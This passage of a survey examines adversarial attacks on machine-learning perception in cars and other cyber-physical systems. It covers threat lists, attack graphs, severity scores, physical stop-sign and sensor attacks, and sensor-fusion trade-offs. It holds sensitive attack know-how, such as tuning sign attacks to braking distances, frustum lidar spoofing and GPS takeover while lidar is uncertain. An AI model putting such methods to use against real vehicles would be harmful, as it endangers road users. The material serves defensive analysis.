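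In STRIDE-AI, an earlier adaptation, the analyst works out how each asset could fail and then sorts the failures under STRIDE's headings. Jaal and Bahsi consider this approach complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering, and find its link to the data-flow diagram unclear. It does have an advantage for sensors, because an analyst can record that a photograph might not match the road before she knows what signal could cause the mismatch.

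Other lists don't require a diagram of the particular system. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, analyzes a generic system. According to Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, it divides that system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identifies 78 risks, with adversarial examples the biggest. McGraw told the outlet that the work was more about identifying risks than addressing them. The institute published a version for large language models in 2024, in which McGraw counts 81 risks.

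Leaving an arrow out of a diagram is unlikely to invalidate a generic list. But "inputs" is a single component in the Berryville scheme, while the car's input passes through a lens, two pieces of software and two links, so the engineer has to apply each risk to each of these herself.

Of the two public catalogues described at the start, MITRE's ATLAS is more likely to make her think of the lens, because it mentions lights aimed at sensors. The capability in the US national taxonomy, "testing data control", is too broad to do that.

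### Attack paths from facts and rules

A list describes threats one at a time, but an attacker may need to combine several weaknesses. MulVAL, an open-source tool for analysing computer networks, finds such combinations. The user supplies facts, such as which programs run on which computers, and rules that state what an attacker can do once certain facts hold. The tool applies the rules repeatedly, and each new conclusion can trigger further rules. The result is an attack graph, which shows every route from the starting facts to the attacker's goal.

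MulVAL originally had no way to represent the difference between an ordinary file and a model's training data. Bitton and colleagues added facts and rules for machine-learning systems, including eleven kinds of access:

- **The system's own parts:** the whole pipeline, the model or its predictions.
- **Data:** raw data, training data, labels, validation data, or a substitute data set that resembles the training data.
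- **Queries:** submitting inputs and receiving either the label alone or the probability of every label.
- **Sensor data:** manipulating what the sensors capture or measure.

The example given for the "sensor data access" category is an attacker who manipulates an object in a camera's view. The category therefore covers attacks on both the scene and the sensor, which need different defences.

One of their rules for adversarial examples looks like this in simplified notation:

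evasion(attacker, model) ← malicious(attacker) ∧ exists(model) ∧ vulnerable(model) ∧ canQuery(attacker, model) ∧ knowsTask(attacker, model).

The arrow means that the left side follows if everything on the right is true. Another rule derives *canQuery* from the network. It requires that the model runs as a service, that the attacker can reach that service, and that its access controls let him in. If a firewall blocks him, *canQuery* is false and this route to the goal disappears from the graph.

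None of the attack techniques that Bitton and colleagues list requires sensor data access, and neither does any rule printed in their paper. A rule for the car could look like this, as an illustration:

evasion(attacker, model) ← malicious(attacker) ∧ feeds(sensor, model) ∧ canReach(attacker, sensor, signal) ∧ responds(sensor, signal) ∧ misleads(signal, model).

MulVAL can import many facts about networks automatically from scanners and vulnerability databases. Network scanners can't detect whether a person on the pavement can shine a light into a lens, so the engineer has to enter *canReach* and *responds* by hand. The last fact, *misleads*, is the reachable-set condition, and she can enter it only after experiments.

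Such a rule would still be useful because it would let the tool combine physical and network steps. Someone attacking the water tank might disturb the level sensor with radio waves and reach the inflow meter through the plant's network. If two teams each examined only one of these steps, each could judge its own step harmless.

### Two routes to the same wrong label

Bitton and colleagues demonstrated their tool on a small company network with a web server, a prediction service and a database of training data. They searched the attack graph for ways to make the model mislabel an input and found two.

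On the direct route, the attacker queries the prediction service over the internet and uses its answers to craft an adversarial example. On the indirect route, the attacker exploits a bug in the web server, uses that server to reach the database, exploits a second bug to alter the training data, and waits for the hourly retraining.

To compare the routes, they multiplied the likelihood of exploiting each weakness by the harm at the end:

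| Route | Likelihood | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Indirect | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The indirect route does twice the harm but needs three successful steps, so the company should block the direct route first.

The likelihoods look more precise than they are, because nobody measured how often these attacks succeed against this network. Instead, the analyst rates each weakness on a three-step scale, and the method converts the ratings to 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71. Every fact that isn't a weakness gets a likelihood of 1. In the illustrative rule for the car, *canReach* would therefore count as certain both for an attacker with a lamp at the roadside and for one who has to hold a radio transmitter 10 centimetres from a sensor inside a locked garage.

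### How eight experts weighed attacks

Bitton and colleagues also built a severity score for types of attack. People find it hard to rank many attributes at once, so the researchers asked eight experts to compare two at a time. In one comparison, the experts judged whether an attacker would find it harder to get a substitute data set or access to sensor data, and by how much.

The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns these comparisons into weights. Suppose an expert judges that access to the model is twice as hard to get as access to a link, and four times as hard as access to a sensor. To be consistent, she must also judge access to a link to be twice as hard to get as access to a sensor. The weights for model, link and sensor are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when scaled to sum to 1.

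If she says instead that the link is only half as hard as the sensor, her answers conflict. The method measures the conflict with a consistency ratio, which would be about 0.19 here. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers whenever the ratio was above 0.1.

The experts considered access to the model the hardest to get, with a weight of 0.144, and access to sensor data among the easiest, with a weight of 0.008. These weights lower an attack's severity score, since an attack is less of a threat if it needs access that is hard to get. The access needed for an attack through a sensor would therefore reduce its score very little. Attacks that need only the model's labels scored 7.9 out of 10, while some attacks on training data scored 5.6.

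That is reasonable for a sticker on a road sign but wrong for a planted hardware fault or a radio attack that needs expensive equipment, so a single weight can't describe all three.

### FRAME and its separate physical route

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, score the attacks on one particular system. Its owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, a chosen attacker and the harm that different failures would cause. For each attack, the software then calculates:

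S = 10 × L × I, with L = 1 − (1 − F_d·R_d)(1 − F_p·R_p).

- ***F_d* and *F_p*** are the feasibility of carrying out the attack digitally and physically. Each comes from multiplying the owner's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, for everything the attack requires.
- ***R_d* and *R_p*** are the success rates of similar attacks in published research.
- ***L*** is the likelihood that at least one of the two routes works.
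- ***I*** is the harm.

If the digital route has a likelihood of 0.2 and the physical one 0.3, *L* is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Unlike a single access category, the formula lets the car's owner record that strangers can't reach the internal links but can easily stand in front of the camera. *L* combines the two routes, so she has to look at each separately to decide what to protect.

The success rates are the weaker part. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from research papers, then checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. Their physical category includes both printed patches and attacks on sensors. When the software finds no close match for a system, it averages results from less similar ones. The estimated success rate for a projector attack on a camera could therefore be based partly on results for stickers, even though daylight defeats only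 the projector attack.

The feasibility scores are also relative. The software rescales them so that the least feasible attack on its list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1, so adding an attack can change the other attacks' scores.

In one demonstration, Shapira and colleagues lowered the scores of some attacks to reflect retraining on adversarial examples. They multiplied each original score by the attack's success rate after retraining, which reduced one score from 5.984 to 1.795. This counts success twice, because the original score already includes a success rate. If an attack worked half the time both before and after retraining, its score would halve even though the retraining had no effect.

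### The lens or the link

Suppose the car's designer can protect either the lens or the link to the classifier, but not both. She rates an attack on each from 0 to 1 for ease of access and for success, using invented numbers. The link attack gets 0.2 for ease of access, because the attacker must first take over a computer in the car, and 0.9 for success. A projector aimed at the lens gets 0.8 for ease of access, and for success it gets 0.4 at dusk and 0 at noon.

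| How she combines ease and success | Link | Lens at dusk | Lens at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with 30% of the weight on ease | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Average, with 60% of the weight on ease | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Ease × success | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0 |

When the scores are averaged, the link ranks first unless ease gets more than about 45% of the weight, in which case the lens at dusk ranks first. The experts who advised Bitton and colleagues gave more weight to the attacker's access and knowledge than to success or harm, which would favour protecting the lens.

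In the noon column, averaging with 60% of the weight on ease gives an attack that never works the same score as the link attack. Multiplication avoids this flaw but doesn't settle the designer's question. If she doubles the link's score because the same preparation may work on many cars, it rises to 0.36 and exceeds the lens's score at dusk.

The weights reflect her priorities, so choosing better ones won't remove this dependence. She can vary them to see whether the order changes. If it does, as here, the scores don't justify leaving either entry point unprotected.

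### Whether the methods find more threats

There is little evidence on whether threat lists, attack graphs and severity scores help analysts. Jaal and Bahsi, Ellison and colleagues, Bitton and colleagues, and Shapira and colleagues each describe how to use a method, but none of them compared analysts who used it with analysts who didn't.

Jaal and Bahsi's four experts agreed that the listed threats were relevant, but they were given a finished list, and commenting on one is easier than finding threats independently. FRAME's evaluation has a similar weakness. Three specialists rated FRAME's accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10 across six systems, none of them a vehicle, but they saw its results first and answered as a group. Their rating therefore does not measure how far separate analysts would agree.

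Bitton and colleagues measured how well eight experts agreed on the relative importance of attributes such as access to a model. The experts scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), where anything above 0.6 counts as strong. The score doesn't measure whether they would find the same threats in the same car.

Ellison and colleagues come closest to testing that. They gave a diagram of a car to two groups of five people, who played a game with 74 cards, each suggesting a STRIDE threat. One group listed 17 threats and the other 16, and only two cards appeared on both lists. This small overlap is weak evidence of disagreement, because each game lasted only about four rounds and two random selections of that size would share only between three and four cards on average. Different cards also led to similar threats, such as a hacked entertainment system that sends commands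 to other parts of the car.

Some of the threats the players listed later turned up in real vehicles. Neither group listed a false physical signal sent to a sensor, though each raised a related problem. One noted that an attacker could inject data through the wireless link from the tyre-pressure sensors, and the other that the driver's display cannot detect whether the reported wheel speed has been checked.

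## When a wrong classification becomes a system failure

If an attacker makes the classifier label a "limit 50" sign "limit 120" in one frame, the car may still keep to a safe speed. Its controller may wait for several matching frames, compare the label with a map, or already be braking for a junction. The harm depends on the action *a = d(y)* taken in response to the label *y*, and on what the car does before and after that action. To find out which wrong labels matter, an analyst has to study the rest of the car as well as the classifier.

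### Perfect and always-wrong classifiers

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) proposed a way to find the dangerous errors without testing every image. Their example is an emergency braking system in which a neural network detects obstacles in a camera image and a controller applies the brakes. The car must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle. Nobody can check this for every input, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

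The method therefore starts by replacing the network with two imaginary classifiers:

1. Assume that the classifier is always right, and compute the set of situations *U⁺* in which the car meets its requirement.
2. Assume that it is always wrong, and compute the corresponding set *U⁻*.
3. Subtract *U⁻* from *U⁺*. What remains is the "region of uncertainty", where the car's safety depends on the classifier.
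4. Search for misclassified images only in that region.
5. Put each error back into the model of the whole car to see whether it breaks the requirement. If it doesn't, narrow the region and search again.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, and the analysis covers four seconds. Braking takes 15 metres, so the car needs 17 metres to stop with the required 2-metre margin. If it never brakes, it travels 60 metres in that time.

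| Starting distance | Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 17 m | Fails | Fails | Lower the speed or improve the brakes |
| 17 to 62 m | Safe | Fails | Search for misleading inputs |
| Over 62 m | Safe | Safe | Nothing, for these four seconds |

Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on Inception-v3, the network that Kurakin and colleagues had fooled with printed pictures. They generated road images, varying the brightness and another car's distance and sideways position. The network misclassified one image of a car too far away to be a hazard. It also misclassified a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road, and that error could lead to a violation. In a later version of the paper, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi argue that engineers needn't make a network robust to inputs that can't cause a system failure, which saves effort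 on devices with little computing power.

The search only samples images, so finding no error doesn't prove that none exists. It also covers ordinary changes to the scene, so for an attacker who shines a light into the lens, the engineer would have to search the reachable set *R(w)* instead.

Using the always-wrong classifier as the worst case can miss a more dangerous one, which is right on the clear road and wrong at the obstacle. The always-wrong classifier would report an obstacle on every clear stretch of road, so the car might brake at once and never reach the real obstacle. The engineer can avoid this problem by letting the imaginary classifier give any label at any moment, but then there is a larger region to search.

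### Stop signs in a simulated drive

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. The researchers printed the altered signs, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 down to 4 metres away. They measured the share of frames in which each detector found the sign at each distance, then deleted detections in a driving simulator to match those shares. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

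The five tested combinations of attack and detector had average success rates against the detector of between 5.2% and 71.2%. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had the highest rate. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, provided that it stopped for an unaltered sign at that speed.

The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore registered the sign while the car still had room to stop.

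A tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in several frames in a row, six in one common setting. If an attack hides the sign in 70% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, it has a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of hiding the sign in six given frames. At 98%, the chance is 89%. The researchers also tested a setting that requires 40 misses in a row, for which the 70% attack has a chance of less than one in a million.

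Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind, in two ways:

- **Realistic sign sizes.** A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image with size *s = fL/D*, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the car takes many photographs in which the sign is small and few in which it is large, so the frequency of a size is proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attackers had treated all sizes in their range as equally common.
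- **Distances that matter.** The redesigned attacks concentrate on the stretch between the farthest point of detection and the braking distance. Any closer, the car can't stop in time even if it detects the sign.

Together, these changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Against the detector YOLO v5 at 35 mph, violations rose from none of ten runs to all ten, although the attack's success rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. The attack thus did more harm than the stickers, which had a success rate of 71.2%.

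The original attacks' failure to cause any violations also depended on the car's settings. When the car braked gently and its tracker dropped the sign after five missed detections, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in half of the runs at 35 mph. Pedestrians were in more danger than the stop-sign results suggest. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned version caused them in about 82%.

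### Tests on four commercial cars

Simulations use research detectors, but manufacturers keep their own detectors secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. For a broader test, Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models whose brands are among the best-selling in the United States (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024).

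The researchers used three published methods for hiding signs and designed each attack on two research detectors, without access to the cars' software. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph signs, but not every car reads both, so there were five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations to test. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

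Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the rest always failed, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar research models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, which still read the 25 mph signs correctly.

The way the cars store signs may partly explain this. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four models still displayed the sign correctly. These models keep a detected sign stored until the car has passed its position, far longer than an ordinary tracker would.

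Such a memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign, and let *x* be the attacker's success rate in each. Treating the stretches as independent, Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated:

- **Hiding a real sign:** *xᵐ*, because the attacker must succeed in every stretch.
- **Creating a false sign:** 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ, because he needs to succeed only once.

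With *x* = 0.5 and five stretches, the chance is 3% for hiding and 97% for creating. When the researchers applied a more detailed version of these formulas to outdoor measurements, the success rate of the Eykholt stickers fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

Memory can't explain all of the cars' resistance, because the one model that didn't store signs withstood every attack and the model that the attacks fooled did store them. The low speed may also have helped. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph, so the detector had many more chances to find the sign.

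The same memory could weaken a defence on the camera's link. Peri and Wool reached their figure of about 15 million years by assuming that an attacker had to guess 52 random frame widths in a row. If a car stored the sign after one second, or 20 frames, the same calculation would give about 29 hours.

### Driving with a single network

Some newer systems replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with one network that turns camera images directly into a path for the car. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on four such planners using recorded driving data. A printed-style patch that stayed the same in every frame led to collisions in 13.6% of cases, compared with 38.4% when the attacker could alter pixels separately in each frame. In one recording, a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate, so success rates can be misleading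 here too.

In closed-loop tests, where each action affects what the camera records next, *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, another planner that writes out its reasoning. Successful attacks clearly made the older version less safe, while the newer one was more resistant. The error in the planned path wasn't enough on its own to predict the harm. In some scenarios the car often left the road even without an attack, which made the attack's effect hard to isolate.

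A conventional pipeline's tracker can absorb brief errors, but Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that sensor fusion and path planning can amplify a perception error when there is little human oversight between the camera and the controls. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign results as a central reason for testing attacks on real hardware with the whole control loop running.

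### Faults between the models in a deployed product

Companies rarely let outsiders publish what they find inside a working product. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) is an exception, written by a team with full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The paper doesn't name the product or give figures, so readers can't check how common each problem was.

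Researchers found that many weaknesses lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In one kind of failure, a model that should have stopped invalid inputs let them through, and later models processed data they weren't built for. For example, in a car that reads speed-limit signs, a detector might crop a round shop logo by mistake. A classifier trained only on road signs then has to give the logo some sign's label, perhaps "limit 50". The code needs a way to reject the crop, because making the classifier more accurate on real signs won't help.

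Evtimov and colleagues also observed that physical adversarial examples in video brought the model's output close to what the attacker wanted in some frames but had no effect in others. They suggest treating this flicker as a possible sign of attack. The check only helps if it runs before the system permanently stores a detection. A car that has stored a false stop sign after one second will keep it even if the following frames show an empty roadside.

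More broadly, they advise making attacks harder, since perfect security is usually impossible. Even attackers who knew every detail of the software seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system could stop responding after several suspicious inputs. That suits an online service or a face-recognition lock, although a stranger could trigger the lockout to keep the owner out. It suits a car less well, because the car can't stop processing images of the road and an attacker can buy the same model and practise on it in private.

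Repairs can also be slow. Other code often depends on the statistical pattern of a model's outputs, so engineers can't simply swap in a safer model. Evtimov and colleagues found it faster to leave the model unchanged and put separate defences in front of it, which engineers could update whenever a new attack appeared.

### An attacker who plans several steps ahead

The attacks so far are meant to cause one wrong decision. An attacker may instead influence a series of a car's decisions, each of which makes the next easier to influence. Soyon Choi, Scott Alfeld and Meiyi Ma modelled this in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preliminary paper from November 2026 with no vehicle tests.

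One model represents the car as a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. The example has six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker knows the rules and wants the car to reach a target state as soon as possible. In each state, the attacker chooses an action and tries to fool the machine-learning models in use there. The attempt succeeds with probability *α*; otherwise, the car does what it would have done anyway. An attack graph shows which steps can follow one another, but the state machine also includes the car's normal behaviour between attempts.

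The result is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices whose outcomes are partly random. Its solution is a policy, which gives the attacker's best action in every state. Because the attacker is in a hurry, the model multiplies later rewards by a discount factor *γ* below 1.

In a simplified case, the attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane. He earns a reward of 1 when the car stops, *γ* is 0.9, and a failed attempt changes nothing. He can first make the car decelerate or first make it start parking, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. An attempt to make the car stop then succeeds with probability 0.2 if it is decelerating and 0.6 if it is parking.

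Let *V* be the value of the present state, *V′* the value of the next one and *p* the chance of getting there. Each attempt costs one round of discounting, so:

V = γ[pV′ + (1 − p)V], which gives V = γpV′ / [1 − γ(1 − p)].

For the step out of lane keeping, *p* is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.818 times the value of the next state.

| Route | Value once there | Value from lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
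| Through decelerating | 0.18 / 0.28 = 0.643 | 0.818 × 0.643 = 0.53 |
| Through parking | 0.54 / 0.64 = 0.844 | 0.818 × 0.844 = 0.69 |

Both opening moves are equally easy, but the attacker should start with parking because of a weakness in the parking software. This weakness determines his choice even while the car is still keeping its lane and not using that software. Even if he could always make the car decelerate on the first attempt, that route would be worth only 0.9 × 0.643 = 0.58.

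The defender also has to anticipate how the attacker will respond. If she hardens the parking software until attacks on it succeed only one time in ten, the value of the parking route to the attacker falls to 0.39. He then switches to decelerating, so his best value drops only from 0.69 to 0.53.

The effect of a false obstacle also depends on how the car is set to drive. Choi and her co-authors point out that a false obstacle in one lane may slow a car set to drive cautiously, while a car tuned to keep moving will drive around it. To stop the second car, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

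The model needs a success probability for every state and action, and few such figures exist for real cars. It also assumes that a failed attack leaves the car's normal choice unchanged. In practice, an attacker who tries to turn "limit 50" into "limit 120" may get "no overtaking" instead. The authors list this problem as future work, along with redesigning the state machine to make attacks less useful.

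### How feedback absorbs or amplifies a false reading

Most machines that move use closed-loop control, in which a sensor measures the effect of each action and the controller corrects the error. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues examined how this affects false sensor readings. It can limit the harm they do, because a heavy machine can't respond to very fast changes. For instance, sound can make a gyroscope report false vibrations, but most of those above about 5 Hz don't affect flight controllers.

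Feedback also makes readings partly predictable. If a car has been braking hard for a second, its speed sensor should show a lower speed, and a large mismatch can trigger an alarm. An attacker can get around a simple check like this by changing the readings gradually, as in the water-tank example.

The same correction can itself cause the harm the attacker wants, as it does in the sound attacks on camera stabilisers and drone gimbals. Errors in rates of change are especially harmful because they build up over time. If a gyroscope over-reports rotation by half a degree per second and nothing else corrects it, the estimated heading will be wrong by 30 degrees after a minute.

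### Combining sensors

Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding others. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. In 41 of them, researchers attacked the sensor input, and in only six did they attack the fusion of several sensors. Those who recommended fusion as a defence offered no evidence that it would stop the attack they had studied.

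Using different models of motion sensor together should offer some protection, because they usually resonate at different frequencies and one tone is unlikely to disturb them all. But extra sensors don't help against interference along a shared power line, and Xiao, Zhu and colleagues add that an attacker may need to fool only the sensor that dominates the combined result.

Systems often combine two measurements by weighting each by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose a car's satellite positioning is usually accurate to 1 metre and its lidar positioning to 0.1 metres. The satellite reading then gets about 1% of the weight, and a false shift of 10 metres moves the combined estimate by only 0.1 metres. If the lidar's error grows to 3 metres, as it might on a featureless road, the satellite reading gets 90% of the weight and the same false shift moves the estimate by 9 metres.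 Xiao, Zhu and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind, in which false satellite signals took over a car's position estimate while its lidar and motion sensors were uncertain.

A dominant sensor can also make fusion look more robust than it is. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed recorded data for five systems that combine a camera with radar. They altered one sensor at a time:

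- **Camera.** The strongest vertical motion blur lowered the standard accuracy score of both object detectors by about 25%. In one system that estimates distances, even the weakest blur raised the average error by 251%.
- **Radar.** Removing 70% of the radar points raised that system's error by less than 3%. Radar distances that were wrong by 200% raised the errors of the three distance estimators by 13% to 21%.

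The systems withstood radar attacks largely because they filtered out most radar points and relied on the camera. For the same reason, the radar couldn't compensate when the camera image was blurred. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating how reliable each sensor is at any moment and checking whether the sensors agree, but they haven't tested these defences.

Agreement between sensors doesn't guarantee safety either, since some attacks fool two sensors together. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, researchers in 2021 made 3D-printed objects that went undetected by both camera and lidar in every fusion system tested. In 2022, another group fooled eight detection programs, some of which combined camera and lidar, by attacking the lidar alone. Their "frustum attack" works because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. False lidar points in line with a real car, but at a different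 distance, still match the camera image.

### When the sensors disagree

A consistency check only detects a conflict, and the designer must still decide how the car should respond. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others. He may want to hide a pedestrian or make the car detect one that isn't there.

| The car brakes if a pedestrian appears to | Chance of hiding a real one | Chance of creating a false one |
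|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 9% | 51% |
| Both of two sensors | 51% | 9% |
| At least two of three sensors | 22% | 22% |

With two sensors, a designer can make it harder to hide a real object only by making it easier to fake one, or the reverse. A system that remembers road signs faces the same trade-off over time. A third sensor helps against both attacks, but only if the attacker can't fool several sensors at once. A 3D-printed object or a shared power line can make that possible.

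When only one sensor reports a pedestrian, braking is usually the safer choice, because a needless stop tends to do less harm than a collision. This changes when an attacker wants the car to stop. The cargo thief that Peri and Wool describe doesn't need a convincing stop sign if the car stops whenever its camera and map disagree. An emergency stop on a motorway can also cause a crash. The car could slow down gradually, ignore the disputed sensor for a few seconds or hand control to the driver, but the designer needs to analyse how an attacker could exploit each response.
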